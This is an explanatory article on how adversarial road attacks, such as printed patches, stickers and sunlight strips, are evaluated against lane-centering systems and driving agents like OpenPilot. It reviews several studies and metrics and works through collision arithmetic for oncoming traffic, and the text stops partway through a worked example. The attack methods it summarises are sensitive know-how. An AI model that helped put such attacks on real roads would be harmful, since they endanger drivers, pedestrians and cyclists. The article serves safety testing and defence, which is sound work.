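# Testing for oncoming vehicles and other hazards outside the lane when adversarial road attacks are evaluated

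## Road attacks, lane centering and the hazards beyond the lane line

An adversarial road attack is a deliberate change to a road's appearance, such as a printed patch or a false marking, that aims to cause a driving error, such as steering out of the lane, braking for no reason or missing a turn, in a car controlled by a driving system. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early case from 2019, in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers as false lane lines and got Tesla's Autopilot to follow them on a stretch of road without lane lines.

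Researchers who test such attacks often count one as successful once any part of the car crosses its lane line, which is called lane departure. Crossing the line does no harm by itself, but the car may then hit an oncoming truck, a concrete barrier or a person walking along the shoulder. A half-metre drift gets the same lane-departure score whether it ends in a small correction or a head-on crash.

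### How lane centering steers a car

Many of the attacks target automated lane centering (ALC), a driver-assistance function that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Sato and colleagues divide a typical ALC system into three steps and give figures for OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from Comma.ai. The version they used, 0.7.0, is old, but its steps are easy to follow.

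Lane detection comes first. A front camera supplies 20 frames a second, and in each frame a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a curve through the points. Lane lines hardly change from one frame to the next, so the network also uses information from the previous frame to steady its output.

For lateral control, the program uses the curves to compute a desired path roughly midway between the two lines. It then calculates the steering angle that would best follow that path, given the car's speed and current steering angle.

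The actuation step sends a hundred steering commands a second. Each can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees, partly because of hardware limits and partly to keep the car stable.

Because of the cap, one bad frame barely moves the car sideways. Five commands fit between two camera frames, so the steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees, even if a patch causes the controller to command 90. At 45 mph (72 km/h), Sato and colleagues put the resulting sideways movement at no more than 0.3 millimetres. Their reference car would have to move 0.735 metres from the centre of the lane to touch the lane line on a US highway, and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

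The car's movements compound from frame to frame. Each steering command starts from the angle the last one reached, a turned wheel keeps changing the car's heading, and the car moves sideways for as long as it points away from the lane. If the movements only added up, reaching the highway line would take 2,450 frames, or about two minutes. In the study's tests on recorded drives, successful attacks took the car out of its lane in under a second on average, or about 18 frames.

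The attack has to fool the detector for many frames in a row. If the detector recovers halfway, the controller steers back toward the centre, as it would after any ordinary drift. Each frame also depends on the earlier ones, because once the car moves left, the camera captures more of the road to the left and the patch appears elsewhere in the picture, which changes the next lane estimate. A test that feeds the detector one picture at a time doesn't capture either effect.

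Later versions of OpenPilot rely less on separate stages. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested version 0.9.7, in which a network goes directly from camera images to the information the car needs to plan its trajectory. They represented the effect of a road patch as an error in the desired curvature, which is how sharply the car is meant to turn. The planned path can therefore bend the wrong way without a false lane line at any stage, but the car still has to follow that path for a while before it leaves the lane.

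### Supervised assistance and driving agents

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car handles every situation). Lane centering alone is Level 1, but combined with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the gap to the car ahead, it makes a Level 2 system. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress that the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tests of attacks on these cars should therefore account for the driver. Sato and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time.

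A driving agent, by contrast, is a complete program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands, including any rules and controllers around its neural network. It follows a whole route, including turns and junctions, and nobody is ready to correct it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined open-source agents that teams had entered between 2019 and 2023 in the CARLA Leaderboard, a simulated driving competition. All of these agents use camera images, some also use laser ranging, and most compare the car's satellite position with target points along the route. In many of them, the neural network predicts waypoints, a short list of positions for the car to pass through, and a conventional feedback controller converts them into steering and throttle.

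A driving agent may have rules that override its neural network. In two of the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked, the program discards the network's waypoints if they point too far away from the next route target, and steers toward the target instead. The route gives such an agent a second source of information about where the road goes, which a patch on the asphalt cannot alter. The lane-centering pipeline in OpenPilot 0.7.0 had no such route information and relied on the human driver to correct its errors. The same misled network can therefore lead to quite different driving in the two kinds of system.

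### What the attacks have in common

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists earlier attacks on lane detection that used shadows, tyre marks, subtle road markings, patches and lane lines projected from drones or shown on digital billboards. Each attack changes what the camera sees without altering the car's software. A successful design usually looks harmless to people. For example, a driver sees a dirty repair in the asphalt and reads the lane correctly, but the network misreads it.

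About two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, which include attacks on signs and other objects as well as roads, assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the target system. A success rate from such a study measures how often a well-informed attacker succeeds, and provides little evidence of how often attacks happen.

### What the car could hit

A hazard outside the lane is anything beyond the lane line that the car could hit or fall into. Which of them are present depends on the road:

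- **Oncoming vehicles**, on any road without a median. Closing speeds add, so two vehicles at 45 mph approach each other at about 40 metres a second.
- **Traffic in an adjacent lane** going the same way, which the car may sideswipe or cut off.
- **Barriers** and other fixed objects, such as the concrete wall along a highway.
- **Parked cars** at the roadside.
- **Pedestrians and cyclists**, on the shoulder, in a cycle lane or about to cross.
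- **The road edge**: a kerb, a ditch, a drop.

Sato and colleagues point out that a car that leaves its lane and stops in time can still be hit by another driver who fails to yield.

Some failures don't involve the lane line. A patch can make the car stop for no reason. Wong and colleagues did this to all three agents they attacked, and each time the benchmark recorded an uncompleted route. Shen and colleagues classify a car stuck on the road as a loss of mobility, since it delays its passengers and blocks traffic behind it. The car can also run into the vehicle in front, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate type of accident.

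An attack can cause more collisions without making the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of printed-patch attacks on planners (programs that choose the car's path), reports these three outcomes as separate rates. On one recorded drive, the patch doubled one planner's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, while the off-road and wrong-way rates stayed at zero for every planner. A score based only on those two rates would have shown no effect. This was a single drive, however, and a planner could still have strayed into a neighbouring lane going the same way.

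### Testing a part or the whole car

One example is a two-lane road with a patch in the lane of the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driving system is being tested) and a truck approaching in the other lane.

In a component-level evaluation, the tester adds the patch to camera images, runs the lane detector on them without the rest of the driving system, and measures how far the detected line bends. The truck may appear in the images, but it does not affect the result because nothing in the test moves.

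A system-level evaluation runs the whole driving system, in a simulator or a real car, and observes what the vehicle does. The test therefore includes the steering cap, the controller, any overruling rules and any emergency braking, all of which may absorb the error. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the works they surveyed, mostly from 2017 to 2021, did this in any form, while the rest evaluated only components.

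That matters because errors in one component often don't affect how the car drives. The survey gives the example of a detector that misses an object still too far away to require emergency braking, and cites an estimate that an attack on object detection could succeed in up to 98% of cases without disturbing the tracking step that follows. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar result, in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the complete system. These cases concern missed objects. The closest example for lanes comes from Wong and colleagues, whose patches bent the network's intended path toward the opposing lane, but the car did not move toward it.

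Even a test that runs the whole system can take place on an empty road and end when a wheel crosses the lane line. Testers must add the truck to the scene and record whether the car hits it.

### Open loop and closed loop

The other distinction is between closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its sensors see next, and open-loop tests, in which they do not. Most open-loop tests use recordings. If the system under test outputs a command to steer hard left, the next frame still comes from a car that drove straight on, and an oncoming truck still passes at a safe distance.

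Mixed arrangements exist as well. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic recordings, sorts tests by where the car's view comes from and who controls the other road users. Applied to the truck, its scheme looks like this:

| Kind of test | Camera view after the car steers left | Behaviour of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The recorded view, from the original path | Follows its recorded path |
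| Typical closed loop | A simulated view from further left | Follows a program that may brake or swerve |
| Mixed, as in DriveE2E | A simulated view from further left | Follows its recorded path whatever the car does |

A replayed truck keeps going where a real driver might have braked, so it can produce crashes that would not have happened in reality. A truck that reacts is only as realistic as the program controlling it, and *DriveE2E* warns that such programs can be unstable or behave oddly.

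Open-loop scores can fail to predict closed-loop driving even without an attack. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners. Across seven planners, the distance between the predicted path and the recorded human one had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving quality (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). A newer open-loop score that checks for collisions and for leaving the drivable area had a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight planners. The correlation for its collision part alone was only 0.45, probably in part because all eight planners already scored close to the maximum.

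Carrying that 0.90 over to road attacks would be risky because it comes from only eight planners, all driving normally. An open-loop test scores a planner in the situations the recorded driver got into, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, while a closed-loop test scores it in the situations its own driving leads to. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop testing cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. Open-loop tests are therefore weakest at evaluating road attacks on lane centering, which consist of accumulating errors and a failure to recover.

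### Do the tests include the truck?

Some studies put an oncoming vehicle or a barrier in the scene, but many score only the lane departure, and a test that includes one hazard seldom includes several. Sato and colleagues placed a barrier, an oncoming truck and cardboard boxes beside the lane, each in a separate trial. Wong and colleagues aimed some of their patches at the opposing lane, but judged the outcome by lane infractions and route completion. Chen and colleagues used six traffic scenarios with cars ahead and a car cutting in, but no oncoming vehicle, and they counted driving out of the lane as the same type of accident as hitting a car alongside.

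## Tests on recorded drives that measure sideways movement

Few early studies of attacks on driving software tested how the car would drive. Shen and colleagues found system-level evaluations for 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in their tables (25.4%) and component-level evaluations for 90.5%, with some works having both. The system-level share was only 7.4% for attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied target. By comparison, researchers who attacked drones tested the whole system every time.

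These counts cover much more than road attacks. Only two of the 54 attacks target lane detection, and both were tested at the system level. The survey's systematic search ended with papers from 2021, so its counts don't show what researchers do now.

One reason for the low share is cost. Shen and colleagues mention a price of $250,000 for a single research vehicle, and testing it also requires a suitable site. Recorded drives are a cheaper way to find out whether an attack would move the car.

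### Turning a recording into a drive

Sato and colleagues let the attacked car leave the recorded path by redrawing each frame to show roughly what the camera would have captured from its new position. For every frame, their program goes through these steps:

1. It converts the picture to a view from above and adds the patch at a fixed place on the road.
2. It shifts and turns that view to match the difference between the attacked car's position and heading and those of the recorded car.
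3. It converts the result back to the driver's view and crops it to the area that the lane detector uses.
4. It runs the lane detector and the steering controller on the new picture, which gives a steering angle.
5. It uses a motion model to work out where that steering angle takes the car by the next frame.

The motion model treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. It uses only the speed, the steering angle and the distance between the axles, and leaves out weight, tyres and air resistance. Only the steering is in a closed loop; the program sets the speed in advance, in this case to the road's speed limit.

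### The road-patch study and its thresholds

Sato and colleagues took their footage from comma2k19, a public collection of more than 33 hours of human driving between San Jose and San Francisco. They picked 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. They used each clip for one attack to the left and one to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The lane-detection model came from OpenPilot 0.7.0, from December 2019.

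An attack counted as successful if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. These distances come from the formula (L − C)/2, where L is the width of the lane and C is the width of the car with its mirrors, so each equals the space on either side of a centred car. For a highway lane of 3.6 metres, the threshold implies a car 2.13 metres wide. For the same car, the local-road threshold implies a lane only 2.7 metres wide.

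The 2.5-second time limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to notice a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, but Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating the attack. These figures describe how long a driver takes to brake, and they assume that a driver who has left the steering to the car needs about as long to take the wheel.

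With the least visible of three patch settings, the attack succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%), and successful attacks took 0.903 seconds on average. With the other two settings, it succeeded in all 80 and was slightly faster. A comparison patch, designed to fool the detector in single frames seen from many positions and angles, succeeded in at most half of the scenarios, even at a length at which the study's own patch always succeeded. Fooling single frames was often not enough to move the car past the threshold.

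The success rate approximates the rate of lane departures, because Sato and colleagues measured movement from the path the car would have taken without the patch, which need not be the centre of the lane. Suppose the car normally runs 0.2 metres right of centre on a highway. If a patch pushes it 0.735 metres left, the attack counts as a success, although the car is still 0.2 metres short of the left lane line.

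The researchers also used the same redrawn frames and motion model to design each patch and to score it, so they tested it under almost exactly the conditions it was designed for. To see how much this mattered, they displaced the car at every control step. The attack still succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios when the car was on average a metre from the position assumed in the design.

The researchers also tested a printed version of the patch on a 1:12 scale paper road, filmed with OpenPilot's own camera. With the patch, the system's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with a predicted 23.4 degrees. Without it, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right. The camera stood still, so this check supports the accuracy of the redrawn images but doesn't test the simulated motion.

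### A clear road ahead

All 40 clips show free-flow driving, with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead of the car, or roughly 100 to 180 metres at 45 mph. Sato and colleagues regard this as the most common situation for using lane centering, and an empty lane also makes the patch easier to insert.

The condition applies only to the vehicle in front. A clip could meet it while trucks passed in the opposite lane, but the trucks would not affect the result because the simulation tracks only the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed. The study examined collisions only in separate trials.

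### End-to-End Lateral Deviation

Developers usually score lane detectors on still images. The standard measure is the accuracy score from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, which is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position.

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, argue that lane detection accuracy is too weakly related to driving. A detected line can be more than 20 pixels off and still guide the car well, as long as it runs parallel to the real one. Distant points count as much as points just ahead of the car, although the near ones matter more for steering, and the lines of neighbouring lanes count as much as those of the car's own lane. A detector that misses the car's own left line and finds the next one over may lose no accuracy, even though the car drifts left.

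They proposed a replacement called End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD), which is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during a test:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, over all times t up to T

Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t, Cₜ is the position of the lane centre at that point of the road, and T is the length of the test. Sato and Chen set T to one second, or 20 frames, because the road-patch attack takes about that long. They used the redrawn-frame method with the steering controller of OpenPilot 0.6.6, and tested four lane detectors of different designs on 100 clips. The patch pushed the car left in half the clips and right in the rest.

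| Lane detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | E2E-LD, no attack | E2E-LD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 68% | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 60% | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 59% | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 51% | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, all four detectors kept the car about equally close to the centre, although PolyLaneNet's accuracy was clearly the lowest. Under attack, the car strayed least with PolyLaneNet. PolyLaneNet fits a smooth curve to each lane line, and in the study's example pictures its lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones, while SCNN's bent sharply.

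Sato and Chen also checked, for each detector, whether accuracy and deviation were correlated across clips. Without an attack, the correlation was between −0.57 and −0.65. Deviation is an error, so a negative correlation would normally mean that the car strayed less in clips with higher accuracy. It is hard to see why they take it as a sign that gains in accuracy may have made driving worse.

Their case is stronger for the attacked clips, where the correlation was between −0.27 and 0.08. A tester could therefore learn very little from image accuracy about how far an attacked car would move.

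The ranking of the detectors is less certain. When Sato and Chen trained all four further on footage from the same source as the test clips, PolyLaneNet's deviation under attack rose to 0.54 metres, slightly above SCNN's 0.52. SCNN also had the highest accuracy under attack in that experiment, so it now ranked first on both measures. The clip-by-clip correlations remained close to zero.

Because E2E-LD takes a lot of computation, the paper also proposes a quicker estimate. It uses the detector's output for one frame, then lets the simulated car follow the true lane centre and records how far it strays. Under attack, the estimate had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 with E2E-LD. Part of that agreement probably arises because the single frames came from drives in which the patch had already moved the car.

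E2E-LD repairs the main fault of the image score, because a detection error counts only to the extent that it moves the car. It also uses the lane centre as its reference, where the road-patch study used the path without an attack. (Lacking road measurements, Sato and Chen derived the centre from the human driver's path.)

The measure leaves out everything beside the lane. Its formula drops the sign of the deviation, so 0.7 metres toward oncoming traffic counts the same as 0.7 metres toward an empty shoulder. Sato and Chen justify the measure by the danger of hitting other vehicles or roadside objects, but their calculation includes neither, and they also assume free-flow driving.

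All four average deviations under attack exceed the 0.285 metres that would take the road-patch study's car to the line on a local road, but none reaches the 0.735 metres needed on a highway. Because of the one-second limit, a longer test would be needed to show whether the car went on to cross the highway line or came back.

### A defence that also brakes

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, used lateral deviation to judge a defence. They noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a patch, and their system treats such a drop as a sign of attack. It then runs a lane-detection network 20 times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the results to estimate how uncertain the lane lines are. It uses this estimate to plan a more cautious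 path. It can also go back to the frame with the highest confidence among the last seven, and it brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

On a recorded drive along a straight four-lane highway at 20 metres a second, the patch moved a car running the original OpenPilot more than 1.5 metres sideways. The defence reduced the deviation by about 66.8%. The recording fixed the car's speed, so this test could not include the braking.

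For that reason, Jiao and colleagues tested patches in the LGSVL driving simulator, varying their position and amount of alteration. The car deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres with the original system and by 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the defended one. They conclude that the defended car stayed in its lane. That holds for a highway, but on the narrow local road in the road-patch study, a car that started from the centre would touch the line after moving 0.285 metres sideways.

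The braking is itself a hazard, because a driver close behind may run into the car. Jiao and colleagues describe no other traffic in either test, and they score only sideways movement. A defence that prevented every lane departure but caused a rear-end collision each time would therefore count as a complete success.

### Sunlight that looks like lane lines

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) examines strips of sunlight inside a shadow, which lane detectors can mistake for painted lines. The researchers searched for effective strips by scoring the share of a strip's pixels that a detector labels as lane marking. Like the TuSimple accuracy, this score is based on images and may be a poor measure of where the car goes. When the researchers added a filter that follows lane lines over time, it blocked 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes. A test on separate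 images would have counted the blocked lanes as successful attacks.

The study used the CARLA simulator with OpenPilot, instead of recordings, to see how a car would drive. A 2026 revision has three scenarios named after their dangers: a missed left turn, a head-on collision and a drive off the road. It reports violation rates of up to 100% in the left-turn and head-on scenarios. In a trial on a real road, the light led a car with a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, out of its lane and into a barrier. Unlike a deviation in metres, these scenarios show where the car is heading when it leaves its lane.

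The researchers also asked whether people would notice the strips, and 83.6% of participants missed them in simulated driving. Sato and colleagues had earlier asked 100 drivers a similar question, using still pictures from a drive. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch began to affect the car.

Both results support the idea behind the 2.5-second limit, that a driver starts to react only once the car begins to swerve. But both concern marks on the road, and neither measures how drivers react when they can see a truck coming. Those drivers may well grab the wheel sooner.

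### The case for recorded drives

If a patch takes the car out of its lane before the driver can react, lane centering has failed, whatever is outside the lane. A test that counts only collisions could miss this failure because, for example, a truck happened to pass two seconds earlier. The car's sideways movement does not depend on when other vehicles pass.

Recorded drives also allow well-controlled comparisons, because a tester can run the same ten seconds of road with and without the patch, or with a defence added, and change nothing else. Sato and colleagues used their 80 scenarios this way to test five defences that filter the camera image. Whenever a filter left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. An experiment of that size on a real road would have required hundreds of drives over patches that are illegal to lay there.

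The footage also contains real asphalt, worn paint and ordinary daylight. A simulator needs a detailed three-dimensional model of the road, and Sato and colleagues chose recordings partly to avoid building one.

### What recorded drives cannot show

Clips with oncoming traffic could supply the missing truck, but the redrawing method would stretch it, because its view from above is accurate only for things that lie flat on the road, such as asphalt and lane lines. It also stretches pedestrians and anything else upright. The method therefore suits a lane detector much better than a system that has to recognise vehicles.

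The pictures also get worse as the car moves further from the recorded path. In an example from Sato and colleagues with a shift of one metre and a turn of ten degrees, the edges are already distorted or missing, although the part that the lane detector uses is still complete. That is enough to follow a car to its lane line, but on a wide road the car may have to go much further before it hits anything.

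The recorded-drive tests also cannot assess automatic emergency braking, because they have no obstacle for it to detect and no speed it can change. The other drivers in the footage cannot react either.

A pooled success rate also doesn't show which way the car left its lane. Sato and colleagues attacked to the left and to the right equally often and combined the results into one rate, 97.5%. On a two-lane American road, a car that leaves its lane to the left enters oncoming traffic, while one that leaves to the right meets the shoulder, a parked car or a cyclist. The combined rate covers all of these cases, as well as roads with nothing beside the lane.

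The exact percentages come from tests of software from around 2019. Chen and colleagues later tested OpenPilot 0.9.7, but they did not use redrawn frames, so their test does not provide updated percentages.

The recorded-drive method produces the attacked car's position, heading and speed for every frame. A tester who adds the position and speed of an oncoming vehicle can calculate whether the two would collide.

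## Calculating when a lane departure becomes a collision

A car that has crossed its lane line hits an oncoming vehicle only if it moves far enough sideways while that vehicle is passing. The following arithmetic uses assumed widths, speeds and traffic to illustrate how far apart a lane departure and a collision can be. It does not predict any particular crash.

### How far the car has to move

As in the road-patch study, L is the width of the lane and C is the width of the car, so a centred car touches the line after moving (L − C)/2. Sato and colleagues based C on a Toyota RAV4, the model the OpenPilot team used to record the comma2k19 footage. The examples below use the 2.13-metre width implied by their thresholds. *Lane Width*, a US Federal Highway Administration design guidance page, lists 3.6 metres for freeway lanes and 2.7 to 3.6 metres for local roads. The road-patch study's local-road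 threshold therefore applies to the narrowest local lanes.

Now add an oncoming vehicle of width D in the middle of its own lane, which is equally wide. The centres of the two vehicles are L apart, and half of each vehicle takes up part of that distance. What remains is the gap between their sides:

gap = L − (C + D)/2

If both vehicles are the same width, the gap is L − C, twice the distance to the line. A truck is wider and leaves less room. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), a paper on scoring lane detectors, gives 2.55 metres as the greatest width that German rules allow.

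| Lane width | Car touches the line | Car touches an oncoming car (2.13 m) | Car touches an oncoming truck (2.55 m) | Car is wholly in the other lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 0.285 m | 0.57 m | 0.36 m | 2.415 m |
| 3.0 m | 0.435 m | 0.87 m | 0.66 m | 2.565 m |
| 3.6 m | 0.735 m | 1.47 m | 1.26 m | 2.865 m |

On the narrowest road, a car that has just reached the line would hit an oncoming car after moving another 28.5 centimetres sideways, but would hit a truck after only 7.5 centimetres. In 3.6-metre lanes, it would hit the oncoming car after another 73.5 centimetres.

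Sato and Chen measured average deviations under attack of 0.38 to 0.72 metres across four detectors. In 2.7-metre lanes, the same deviations would take the car into the side of a passing truck with all four detectors, but into an oncoming car only with UltraFast (0.58 metres) and LaneATT (0.72 metres). UltraFast's deviation is just one centimetre more than the distance needed to hit the oncoming car.

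The error in such a calculation is far larger than a centimetre. Few drivers keep exactly to the middle of their lane, and an oncoming car that is 0.2 metres closer to the centre line cuts the gap from 0.57 to 0.37 metres. The formula also treats both vehicles as parallel to the road, but a car leaving its lane is at an angle to the road. If a 4.6-metre-long car turns five degrees about its centre, its front corner sticks out another 0.2 metres.

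The last column of the table matters for tests that wait until the car is driving the wrong way. *Drift with Devil* (2020), a study of attacks that feed false satellite positions to self-driving cars, reports separate success rates for leaving the road and for wrong-way driving. On a narrow road, the car would hit an oncoming car after drifting 0.57 metres. A tester who counts wrong-way driving only once the whole car is in the other lane would start counting nearly two metres beyond that point.

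On the other side of the lane, the distance to a wall or a ditch is (L − C)/2 plus the width of any shoulder, which lane width does not include. With a shoulder of 1.2 metres, a car in a 3.6-metre lane would have to move 1.935 metres to scrape a barrier. Without a shoulder, the car would touch the barrier as soon as it reached the edge of the lane.

### How much time the driver has

At 45 mph, a car covers 20.1 metres a second. During the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a driver's reaction, it travels about 50 metres toward a barrier. If the hazard is instead a car approaching at the same speed, the distance between the two cars shrinks by about 100 metres.

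Braking to a stop from 45 mph takes another 27 metres at a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The barrier would therefore have to be at least 77 metres ahead when the driver's 2.5-second reaction time begins. Two cars heading for each other would need 154 metres, assuming that both drivers take 2.5 seconds to react and then brake equally hard.

Successful attacks in the road-patch study took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car to the threshold. In that time, two cars at 45 mph close about 36 metres. Consider three oncoming cars on a road with 2.7-metre lanes, at different distances when the ego vehicle starts to swerve:

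- The car 36 metres away draws level just as the ego vehicle touches the line. There are still 28.5 centimetres between them, so the test records a departure and nobody crashes.
- The car 100 metres away arrives after 2.5 seconds, when an attentive driver is only beginning to correct the steering. By then the ego vehicle may well be far enough over to hit it.
- The car 200 metres away arrives after five seconds, which may be long enough for the driver to have steered back.

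The time the ego vehicle takes to get from the line to the oncoming car depends on the ego vehicle's heading. At an angle of two degrees to the road, it moves sideways at about 0.7 metres a second. It would cover the last 28.5 centimetres on the narrow road in 0.4 seconds, and the last 73.5 centimetres between 3.6-metre lanes in just over a second. In either case, a warning that sounds when the wheel crosses the line would come too late for most drivers.

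Drivers may take longer than 2.5 seconds to react. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. Two cars driving towards each other at 45 mph each close about 250 metres in that time.

Time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds and directions, is a poor warning of this kind of crash. While both vehicles stay in their lanes, their paths never meet, so TTC is undefined however close they are about to pass. It can be calculated only once the ego vehicle has turned toward the other lane. If the oncoming car is then 40 metres away and the closing speed is 40 m/s, the first TTC value is one second.

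### How often a vehicle is in the way

A car that strays into an empty lane hits nothing, so the chance of a collision also depends on traffic. Let q be the oncoming flow, meaning the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point each second, and let u be their speed. They are then u/q metres apart on average, so each metre of road holds q/u vehicles. An ego vehicle with speed v approaches them at v + u. It therefore meets (q/u)(v + u) of them each second, which simplifies to q(1 + v/u). Over a time T in the other lane, the expected number of encounters is

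N = q(1 + v/u)T

If 600 oncoming vehicles pass a fixed point each hour, one passes every six seconds on average. An ego vehicle driving toward them at the same speed meets them twice as often, so in two seconds it meets an average of N = 2 × 2/6 = 0.67 vehicles. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−N), or 49%.

| Oncoming vehicles an hour | 0.5 s in the other lane | 2 s | 5 s |
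|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| 600 | 15% | 49% | 81% |
| 1,200 | 28% | 74% | 96% |

Even if the patch, the car and the lane-departure rate were identical in all nine cells, an attack during the evening rush would cause many more crashes than one in the middle of the night. A success rate measured on an empty road does not capture this difference.

Two seconds is a plausible assumption. If the car crosses the line after 0.9 seconds and the driver starts to correct it after 2.5, it spends 1.6 seconds beyond the line before it starts to return. The recorded-drive studies can't provide a better figure, because the road-patch study measures the time to reach the threshold, and Sato and Chen stop measuring after one second.

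The formula counts encounters, and an encounter becomes a crash only if the ego vehicle is far enough into the oncoming lane and neither driver avoids it. Oncoming drivers brake and swerve, so the percentages overstate the risk of a crash. They are also too high where vehicles travel in bunches, behind a slow truck or after a traffic light, because the gaps between bunches are longer. But the formula treats vehicles as points, which makes the percentages too low. Allowing for two cars each 4.6 metres long raises the 49% to about 52%.

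A neighbouring lane in the same direction is much less dangerous by this measure. If everyone drives at the same speed, the ego vehicle can hit only a car that is already alongside. With 600 vehicles an hour at 45 mph, cars are about 121 metres apart, and the chance that one is at least partly alongside the ego vehicle is about 7%. The impact would also be a sideswipe at nearly equal speeds, rather than the head-on crash at a closing speed of 40 metres a second that could happen in the oncoming lane.

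### The Lane Safety Metric

Gamerdinger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen built that difference in severity into the Lane Safety Metric (LSM), which scores a lane detector's output on each camera frame from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. They object that a deviation in metres, such as the one Sato and Chen proposed, leaves out the vehicle and its surroundings. If the detector finds only one of the two lane lines, the LSM is 0 because the width of the lane is unknown. Otherwise the calculation has three steps.

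It begins with detection range. The detector must find both lines far enough ahead for the car to stop if the lane ends. The required distance is

d = 1.1 × (v₀t + v₀²/2a)

where v₀ is the car's speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, a is its deceleration, and the factor 1.1 adds a 10% margin. At 45 mph and 7.5 metres per second squared, this comes to about 30 metres plus the delay. A detector that reaches this distance scores 1 for range. If it falls short, the metric works out how fast the car would still be going after braking over the distance that the detector did cover, and converts that speed into a score.

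Gamerdinger and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h whose detector finds the right-hand lane line for 60 metres but the left-hand line for only 30. After 30 metres of braking, the car is still moving at 17.9 metres a second, so the detector scores 0 on their measure. The same detector does well on the usual measures, since nearly every point it marked was correct and it found about 75% of the points it should have.

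The metric next measures lateral accuracy, the distance between the centre of the detected lane and the centre of the real one. As in the threshold for lane departure, the limit is half the difference between lane width and vehicle width, but the metric allows only 80% of it to keep some distance from the line. The score falls linearly from 1 to 0.8 as the error grows to this reduced limit. An error counts only if it continues for at least the distance the car covers during the delay t, so one stray point does not count against a frame.

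Measuring from the centre is useful because a car that follows the middle of the detected lines still drives correctly when the detector places both lines too far out by the same amount. In a constructed case of this kind, the standard measures fell to about 0, while the LSM score was 0.95.

When the lateral error passes the 80% limit, the metric turns to what lies beside the lane. It sorts the neighbouring strip into four types: a lane in the same direction, an oncoming lane, a space for pedestrians or cyclists, or no lane at all. From the ego vehicle's speed, the speed limit of the neighbouring lane and the angle between the two lanes, it estimates the speed of an impact. Gamerdinger and colleagues set the bands with the help of studies of real injuries:

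| Score | Impact speed, other vehicles | Impact speed, pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.6 | below 8.3 m/s | below 3.0 m/s |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 8.4 to 13.9 m/s | 3.1 to 8.3 m/s |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 14.0 to 16.7 m/s | 8.4 to 11.1 m/s |
| 0.0 | above 16.7 m/s | above 11.1 m/s |

The final score is the lower of the range score and a second score, which is for lateral accuracy up to the 80% limit and for the surroundings past it, so a good result for one cannot make up for a bad result for the other.

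### The same error beside two different lanes

Suppose the 2.13-metre-wide car drives at 45 mph in a 2.7-metre lane, and its detector places the centre of the lane 0.3 metres too far left. The detector detects the lane far enough ahead, so only the lateral error matters. A centred car has 0.285 metres of space on each side. The metric allows an error of up to 80% of that, or 0.228 metres, so the 0.3-metre error exceeds the limit.

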